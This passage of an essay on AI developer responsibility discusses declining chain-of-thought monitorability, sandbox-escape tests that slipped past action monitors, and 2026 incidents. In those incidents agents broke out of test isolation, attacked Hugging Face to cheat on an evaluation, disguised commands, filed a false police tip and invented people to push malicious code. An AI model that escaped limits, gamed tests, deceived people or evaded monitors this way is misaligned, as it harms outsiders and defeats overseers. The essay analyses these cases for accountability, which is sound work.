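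The study also found that control fell by more than a factor of ten in a small open model during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This raised the hope that ordinary training might keep reasoning honest as a side effect. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study, found that reinforcement learning can also increase control, as can training on text written by other models.

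A model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning is only indirect evidence that it can hide misbehaviour. The Russian business site Инк reported that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. The institute's tests of control all used explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often models edit their reasoning unprompted. Even a capable model had difficulty consistently leaving something out over tens of thousands of words.

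### Work without written reasoning

A model might also be able to do a task without writing out its reasoning, which would leave a monitor no reasoning to read. The institute measures this ability with mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work, but the jump is large.

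Wang and colleagues found that models with lower *perplexity* after their first stage of training could do more without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship. Lowering perplexity is a main aim of the first stage of training, so the result suggests that reasoning text will become less informative as models improve in the ordinary way. Some design choices have the same effect, which is relevant to whether developers caused the problem.

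*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) intervened in the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitoring sometimes failed even when a model could not reach its answer without writing out its reasoning. Many researchers had hoped that hard tasks would remain safe to monitor, because a model that must write out its reasoning to succeed would have to reveal it. The models tested were not among the most capable, but the finding shows that the text cannot be trusted just because the model needs it.

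Models may not need much reasoning to misbehave. Help Net Security reported that when the institute caught five models cheating in its cybersecurity tests, some had written hardly any reasoning about the step that broke the rules. Others discussed in their reasoning whether the step would be cheating, then took it. A monitor could have caught the second group by reading their reasoning, but could have caught the first only from their actions.

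### Watching actions alone

Actions are harder to hide than reasoning, but they can be ambiguous. An agent that copies a file may be making a backup or stealing data. In another of the institute's December experiments, researchers told models to escape from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning.

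In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, according to 凤凰网科技. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. These results are weak evidence of how often the released model would escape, because the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. But they show that a monitor good enough for last year's models can miss much more with new ones, even when the developer has changed nothing else.

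This makes a drop in warnings harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often. But the number of warnings would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved just as often and the monitors had caught half as much of it. To tell which happened, OpenAI would need to know how much its monitors miss with each model, which is the quantity *d* in the calculation of how many tests are enough.

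In its December summary, AISI describes monitoring as a core way to stop agents before they cause harm, and the results support continuing to use it. Monitoring works best when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But the institute sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Can developers restore what they are losing?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) provides some evidence that training can make a model's reasoning text more informative. In models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, in some cases because training had put pressure on them to get past a monitor, the paper's method largely restored the reasoning's usefulness for monitoring. In models without that damage, it made monitors that read the reasoning better at predicting behaviour on three safety benchmarks. The method used no feedback from a monitor, which avoids teaching a model to deceive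 a particular monitor. Nobody has yet shown that it works on the most capable models or that its effects survive their later training.

Developers can also look inside a model. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model's answer relied on a hint it had been given. Some models reasoned in text and others in internal states that people cannot read. The type of task and how much access the monitor had to the model's internals affected detection more than whether the reasoning was in text. Relying on a hint is much simpler to detect than planning a deception, but the result suggests that losing readable text need not mean an equal loss of oversight. Because access matters, a developer with full access may be able to verify behaviour that its customers cannot.

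Simple versions of this method are already in use. More advanced ones are still experimental, and the May report treats them as a promising fallback that is not ready to replace reasoning text.

The institute has told the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have significant limits and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It wrote this in a November 2026 letter about the growing risks, which Burnham asked it to publish, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The lack of reliable evidence does not mean that the techniques will fail, and the institute describes itself as highly uncertain about whether AI will outpace people's ability to oversee it. But the institute tests the leading models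 before release, so it would be well placed to know if good evidence existed.

### Consequences for the five views

The theorems give little support to the view that duty ends where ability ends, although they look like its best support. They excuse developers from predicting what every possible program will do, which no one had asked them to do. They also give little support to a duty not to deploy, because a rule against releasing anything without a proof of safety would ban nearly all software. They are a reason to build certificates for the work that can have them, and to use the automatic limits that critics of human review recommend, since a limit can work without a prediction. They don't affect whether developers are answerable for their systems, because answerability does not depend on foresight.

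No developer can run three billion day-long tests, so on the first view no developer has a duty to. But a developer can work out how low a failure rate its tests have established and compare that with the rate the possible harm requires. If neither tests nor a separate barrier can bring the proven rate low enough for that harm, the duty not to deploy applies. If the harm is bearable, a proven limit on the failure rate also lets the developer plan for compensation. At 100,000 tasks a day and a rate below one in a million, it should expect fewer than 37 failures a year. If each does $20,000 of damage, it can set aside $730,000. Without such a limit, neither the developer nor an insurer knows how much to set aside.

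Evaluation awareness weakens the case for releasing a system in stages, because each stage is a kind of test that the model may recognise. It also weakens the defence that the expected harm was small enough to justify the release, because estimates of harm usually come from tests. Developers that rely on tests therefore have a duty to make them more like real use. The view that developers must answer for the harm their systems cause is least affected, because it depends on what the system did to someone in use.

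The decline in monitorability is a problem for the first view, which implies that developers owed less supervision for the models of late 2026 than for those of early 2026, even though the later models were more capable and harder to read. On the view that developers must build the means to supervise, the decline increases their duty, and early success in training models to be more monitorable makes it hard to argue that they can't meet it. The sandbox results also suggest that replacing human reviewers with AI monitors is risky, so a developer that does this also needs firm limits on what its agents can access.

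The institute's letter matters most for future systems. The duty not to deploy will apply to a substantially more capable system unless its developer first produces new evidence. A developer that releases one without that evidence will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen a failure of oversight.

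## Whether developers caused the inability they plead

A developer that cannot follow what its systems do may not be excused by that inability, because its own decisions affect how readable a model's reasoning is, how many agents are running, and how closely anyone monitors them. Similarly, a night watchman who misses a burglar because he was asleep has no excuse if he took a sleeping pill at the start of his shift.

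### The promise and the cinema

In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against the principle that ought implies can, using the example of a man who makes himself unable to keep a promise. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to see a film at a cinema he knows is 65 minutes from the meeting place. Once he is there, he cannot keep his promise. If ought implies can, he has escaped his duty to keep it by going to the cinema. Sinnott-Armstrong thought this absurd and concluded that Adams still ought to meet Brown at six.

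He also explained why the principle seems true. People usually tell someone what they ought to do as advice, and it is pointless to advise the impossible. But if Brown is still waiting at ten past six and says that Adams ought to be there, Brown is complaining, and the complaint can be fair even though Adams is an hour away.

Defenders of the principle reply that duties change over time. The principle requires only that at any moment when Adams has a duty to meet Brown at six, he can still do so. At noon he has the duty and can fulfil it. Once he is at the cinema, he can no longer meet Brown at six, so he no longer has the duty. He still did wrong, because he had the duty when he set off and going to the cinema broke it. He is to blame for that, and he owes Brown an apology.

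Ordinary usage seems to favour Sinnott-Armstrong. In an experiment published by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues in 2016, most participants judged that a man ought to keep a promise he could not keep, but only when the inability was his own fault. But the participants may have been using "ought" only to express blame, and defenders of the principle also blame Adams.

So both sides hold Adams responsible, but for different acts. Sinnott-Armstrong's view implies that the company with 5,000 changes a day breaches a duty whenever it fails to read a change it ought to have read. The reply implies that the company did wrong earlier, by deciding to run more agents than its reviewers could follow. The difference affects who should answer for the failure, since the executive who raised the number of agents may have left before the current managers arrived.

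Which view is right matters less to what the company should do now. Unlike Adams, who cannot go back to noon, the company can cut its agents' output tomorrow. The inability lasts only as long as the company keeps making the choice that causes it, so on either view the company has a duty today that it can fulfil.

### Culpable ignorance

Adams knew what he was doing. Other people do harm because they failed to learn something, and in 1983 Holly Smith examined when they are to blame for it. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He thinks the treatment is correct because he never read the journal issue that reported the danger. Smith called a failure like his, which leaves someone ignorant later, a *benighting act*. If the benighting act was blameworthy, the result is *culpable ignorance*. Philosophers call it *tracing* when they explain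 someone's responsibility for a later act by an earlier choice.

Tracing does not settle how much blame the doctor deserves. Skipping a journal issue is a minor fault, but blinding a baby is a terrible harm. If he is to blame only for skipping the issue, he deserves no more blame than a colleague who also skipped it but treated no premature babies that month. If he is also to blame for the injury, he deserves much more than the colleague, although they differ only in luck.

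Developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Leaving monitors off one kind of test saves some computing power and usually causes no harm. If an agent then breaks into another company's systems, it seems fairest to judge the decision by the risk the developer could have seen at the time, and to set compensation by the damage. The developer might then deserve only mild blame but still owe a lot of money.

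### Choices that make systems harder to supervise

Some training teaches a model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning text. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that cheated on coding tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. When they penalised it for these statements, it eventually stopped making them but kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. A developer that ignores this advice and later pleads that it could not tell what its model was planning is in much the same position as Adams.

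Other training reduces oversight only as a by-product. As models get better at predicting text, they can do more without written reasoning, but developers had less reason to expect this before OpenAI's researchers measured it in 2026. A developer that now trains a model in the ordinary way can foresee some loss of oversight. Going ahead may still be right, since the same training makes the model more useful, but the developer should then plan other ways to monitor it.

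A developer can calculate in advance how many agents it will be able to check. The Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, considered a similar problem in *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935). A company operated five trawlers, one of them hired, and needed a government licence to fish with each. It received only three licences and assigned them all to other boats. It then argued that it need not pay for the hired trawler because it could no longer legally fish with it. The court held that the company had to pay, since its own choice had left that boat without a licence.

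The software company with 5,000 changes has a weaker case than the fishing company. The government limited the number of licences, but nobody limited how many reviewers the software company could hire or forced it to increase its output. Like the fishing company, it chose where to use its limited capacity, and it could have used its 200 reviews on the riskiest changes.

### Directors who save money on monitoring

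Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that company directors may be liable for underfunding. Nearly all the leading American developers are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have had a *duty of oversight* since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. They breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior officers within their own areas of responsibility.

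The Stanford argument covers only AI systems that make lasting changes to their own improvement process, get better at making those changes with each round, and need little human approval. Agents that write ordinary product software would not qualify. A company might make a qualifying system impossible to supervise by switching off permanent logs to gain speed, or by letting a model deploy its own code. Monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce, so companies that skip it are making a rational decision to save money. Stanford Law School therefore concludes that the failure to monitor is deliberate rather than careless.

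That conclusion does not follow for a company that buys a cheap monitor and honestly thinks it is good enough. Its spending decision is deliberate, but Delaware courts require bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing to act as they should. Stanford Law School accepts this requirement. Hackers once used software updates from SolarWinds to get into thousands of its customers' networks, and the courts dismissed a claim against its directors because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. A claim would be strongest if advisers had told a board that particular design choices would make a system impossible to monitor, and the board had approved those choices without adequate controls. Nobody has yet brought such a case, but courts would judge the board by what it knew at deployment, not by what happened later.

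The bad-faith test gives directors a reason not to ask questions, because directors who were never warned are safer than those who went ahead despite a warning. *Caremark* limits this advantage by making it a breach to have no reporting system at all, which in effect prohibits one kind of benighting act. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so an outsider harmed by an AI agent cannot sue for a breach of it. That person could still use board minutes showing that the directors turned down a monitor to save money, which would make it hard for the company to plead that it could not have known.

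### Could not see, or did not look

An organisation *could not see* misbehaviour if no evidence it could reasonably have collected would have revealed it. It *did not look* if the evidence existed or could easily have been collected, but nobody examined it. Four incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to apply this distinction. All four happened during testing, not in products customers were using.

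| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Delay before the organisation running the agents knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 20 July | 9 days |
| A Claude model got into an outside organisation's systems | January | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months |
| A Claude model sent police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days |
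| Agents in an AISI test acted against real people | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | 3 days |

The break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated left messages for each other on an internal service and used that service to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test.

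Some of this was hard to see. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the internal service. They also produced an enormous record, which three outside researchers spent six days examining at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

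It was much easier to see that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the team on call advised that they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the internal service and it stopped working. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the agents' access and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

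OpenAI already had monitors reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A monitor in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its detection using what it learned from the incident. But some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and even a fairly simple monitor might have caught that.

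This was mainly a failure to look. The evidence for the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response, but a company has little reason to invent warnings it ignored. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Even so, OpenAI took hours to stop the training run that got onto the internet in September.

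After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, as its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

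The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. No human could have read all those records. But testing whether a computer can reach the internet takes seconds, so the act that caused the ignorance was probably starting the tests without checking the connection.

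The false police tip came from a different process, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form claiming to remember someone near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

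Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic could argue that it missed the tip for the first 72 days because one form was hard to find among so many records, although a ban on submitting forms would have had little downside and made the search unnecessary. An inability to verify cannot explain the nine days after the discovery, because Anthropic already knew about the tip. It may have needed some of that time to investigate, but it could have told the police before it finished.

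Anthropic ended the process that had produced the tip. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another new safeguard, which detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. These measures are better than more searching, because a search finds misbehaviour only after it has happened.

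AISI's own incident is a useful comparison because the institute specialises in testing for dangerous behaviour. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

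A general security alert about unusual data transfers exposed the activity on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

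Live monitoring might not have made every case clear. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that accepted this reasoning might mistake an attack for part of the exercise. But AISI knew that the internet connection was real, so a monitor told this could have flagged any attempt to contact an outsider, regardless of the model's reasoning.

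### How far back tracing may go

Every inability can be traced to some earlier choice. A developer that cannot read its model's reasoning, for example, could have designed a different model, hired different researchers or not gone into business. If any such choice counted as causing the inability, no developer would have an excuse, even for a failure that nobody could have expected.

In 2005 the philosopher Manuel Vargas illustrated the problem with a teenager called Jeff, who deliberately makes himself obnoxious to become popular. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees without noticing that he is being cruel. At 15 he could not have foreseen those dismissals, so it seems unfair to trace his fault back that far. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff needed to foresee only the general kind of result, that he would treat people badly. By that standard,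 OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents which had already escaped their limits might do so again and harm someone outside, not that they would attack Hugging Face in particular.

Gideon Rosen reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2004, that confident blame is rarely justified. He argued that people are to blame for acting out of ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong, and that we can rarely be sure anyone did. This is a serious difficulty with private individuals, whose past thoughts leave no record, but organisations keep alerts, risk assessments and minutes that can establish what their staff knew and when. Rosen's condition is also very demanding, because most people would blame the doctor for neglecting his reading even if he never thought this was wrong.

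A reasonable limit is to count an inability as self-made only if, when the organisation made the choice that caused it, it could have foreseen that kind of inability and had an acceptable alternative. Opening an AI company does not meet these conditions, because the company could still have supervised whatever it went on to build. AISI's original decision to allow internet access probably does not meet them either, since earlier models gave less cause for concern. Keeping that access for much more capable models does meet them, as does OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July without running the monitors it already had.

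In both cases the fault lies in a later choice, made when the organisation had more evidence than at the start. Investigators should therefore work backwards from the harm and stop at the most recent choice that passes the test. That choice is usually the best documented, and the people who made it are more likely to still be there to explain it. If they say that they saw the risk and accepted it because a rival would have gone ahead anyway, they are trying to justify the choice and are no longer pleading inability.

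## Whether competition excuses going ahead

The executive who added agents at the company with 5,000 changes a day might say she had no real choice. If she had limited output to what her reviewers could read, she might argue, her customers would have left for a rival that didn't review its changes. Leading AI developers make the same argument about far more dangerous systems.

### If the careful developer stops

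Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. There would be just as many unsupervised systems, run by less careful people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that when many companies can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends heavily on how they build it.

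The argument depends on four premises. Rivals must be close enough to take the careful developer's place, less careful than it is, and unlikely to slow down if it does. Staying ahead must also help the careful developer make AI safer, through its research or its example. If all four are true, a developer that refuses to deploy a system nobody can supervise makes everyone less safe.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it. Anyone who cares only about results must tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked people's special responsibility for what they themselves do. A similar worry applies to developers, although the example does not prove that George should refuse. The competition argument is a justification, so a developer that relies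 on it still has to answer to the people its system hurts, and they may not accept the defence that a rival would have hurt more people.

### Two firms with fifty customers each

Suppose a careful firm and a careless one each sell AI agents to 50 customers. Each customer of the careful firm adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, and each customer of the careless firm adds 4 in 10,000. Adding up these small risks gives 0.5% for the careful firm and 2% for the careless one, or 2.5% in total. If the careful firm stops and all its customers switch, the careless firm has 100 customers and the total rises to 4%, so going ahead is safer in this case.

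Some customers might do without agents instead. If only ten switch, the careless firm has 60 customers and the total is 2.4%, so stopping is slightly safer. Let *r* be the share of customers who would switch, *a* the careful firm's risk per customer, and *b* its rival's. Going ahead lowers the total risk only if

*r* > *a*/*b*

Here *a*/*b* is a quarter, so more than a quarter of the customers would have to switch. If the careful firm were only 10% safer than its rival, more than 90% would have to switch.

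Going ahead may also make the careless firm hurry. If competition leads it to skip tests, and its risk per customer rises to 8 in 10,000, the total risk is 4.5%. That is worse than the 4% if the careless firm had every customer and no reason to rush.

Now suppose the two firms are equally careful, but each thinks the other is reckless. Each adds a risk of 3 in 10,000 per customer when working at its own pace and 5 in 10,000 when racing. If both waited for better tests, the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000.

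| What the firms do | Actual risk in a year of use |
|---|---|
| Both race | 5% |
| One stops and the other takes all the customers | 3% |
| Both wait for better tests, then go ahead | 1% |

When two firms each believe that the other would cause an 8% risk if left alone, both will go ahead to prevent that. Together they produce a 5% risk, which is higher than it would have been if either had stopped. Neither can discover its mistake without reliable information about the other.

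Firms can also get stuck in a race even when they judge each other's safety correctly. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two players. In one of the model's four outcomes, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other would carry on. The larger the winner's advantage, the smaller the range of agreements that both would rationally accept.

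### Close, careless and unmoved?

The first premise is true of the two leading companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. But if a developer has only one close rival, it needs only that rival to stop with it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

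Outsiders can hardly check whether a company's rivals are less careful than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) explains that published information rarely shows exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he had once considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, but said that neither was acting responsibly. He is only one witness. Each company also has an interest in believing that its rivals are less careful.

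Some evidence suggests that restraint influences rivals. That same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These were promises, though, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that nobody knew how far the companies would go.

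The fourth premise, that staying ahead improves safety, has a good example in its favour. If a less careful company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, it might not have limited the release as Anthropic did. But a lead supports less safety research than the argument suggests. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, and some safety work depends more on people than on computers.

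Amodei's own statements also weaken this premise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, safety researchers could learn a great deal before anyone builds a stronger model. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also accepts that a company can raise safety standards from second place. The evidence therefore supports staying close to the frontier more than advancing it.

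### "Cannot stop" and "will not stop"

Developers sometimes say they cannot stop. In early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If that is literally true, developers would have no duty to slow down alone, on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

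In 2011 the philosopher David Estlund argued that unwillingness does not cancel a requirement. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside might say that he is too selfish to do anything else. Even if he is right about his character, he still ought to take his rubbish home. Estlund counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and didn't give up. The man would succeed if he tried, so he is able to take his rubbish home but unwilling to.

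An AI company is able to stop training, as OpenAI's two pauses show. A long pause might drive away a company's customers or even bankrupt it, but the company could still choose to pause. A chief executive might be unable to keep a company paused if its investors would replace her. But the investors could allow the pause, so the company as a whole is able to stop.

A developer may be unable to change what its rival will do, so it can reasonably plan around the rival's choices, but it cannot treat its own choices as fixed in the same way. When two developers each go ahead because the other will, each one's refusal to stop becomes the other's excuse. If both would in fact stop together, neither excuse is valid, and both have a duty to find out whether they would.

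### What several firms can do together

Suppose two hikers find a third trapped under a fallen tree. Neither can lift it alone, so neither has a duty to, but it would be absurd to let both walk away when they could lift it together. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a group of strangers can be responsible for failing to act when it is obvious what they should do, as when train passengers could together stop a violent attack. She thought that when it is less obvious, they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves.

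A joint duty still requires something of each member. Each hiker must offer to help, and must take hold of the tree if the other does. Similarly, a developer can announce the conditions under which it would stop, let outsiders check that it keeps to them, and help remove obstacles to an agreement.

Developers have done some of this. Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at global coordination that would include China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

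Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support, but Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This limits what companies can agree, but it is a weaker excuse for going ahead than it seems, because a company that sets its own conditions for pausing and keeps to them is on much safer legal ground than one that fixes a joint speed limit with its rivals.

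Companies can also cooperate when the government wants them to. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, but the auditors could give rivals some of the information they need about one another.

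### What three companies have promised

Each of the three leading developers has a *safety framework*, a published set of rules for which safeguards each danger requires. The three are Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
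|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | With a clear lead, it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | It halts development at "critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | It deploys risky models "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" |
| Rivals' conduct | On its advice to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |
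| Insufficient evidence | About rivals, it will "use our best judgment to deal with uncertainty" | It has treated a system as high-risk as a precaution | It starts regular risk assessments once "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" |

OpenAI attaches four conditions to its clause about rivals. The company must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Even so, one reckless company could lead more careful ones to lower their standards. The clause is also evidence against the premise that rivals don't influence one another, since OpenAI has announced that a rival's conduct may change its own.

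Google makes a useful distinction. It lists rivals' models as a consideration when the danger is that people will misuse a model, but not when the danger is that the model itself will escape control. This makes sense. A terrorist who can already use a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one, but an uncontrolled model is just as dangerous when a rival has one too. Competition is therefore a weaker reason to release a system that nobody can supervise than one that people might misuse. (Google does let rivals' standards influence how well it protects such a model against theft.)

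Anthropic's policy commits it to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures. Since such evidence is hard to get, uncertainty about rivals usually leaves Anthropic free to go ahead. But the policy also says the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

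### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead, "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the commitment before it had been tested.

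*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a reasonable reply to people who say Anthropic broke its word. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks the harder question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

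The new policy does make the competition argument easier to examine. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report. The report must also describe what Anthropic knows about its rivals' safeguards and what the company has done to encourage regulation.

On 5 November 2026 METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, reported that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days later the company said it had met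 the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold.

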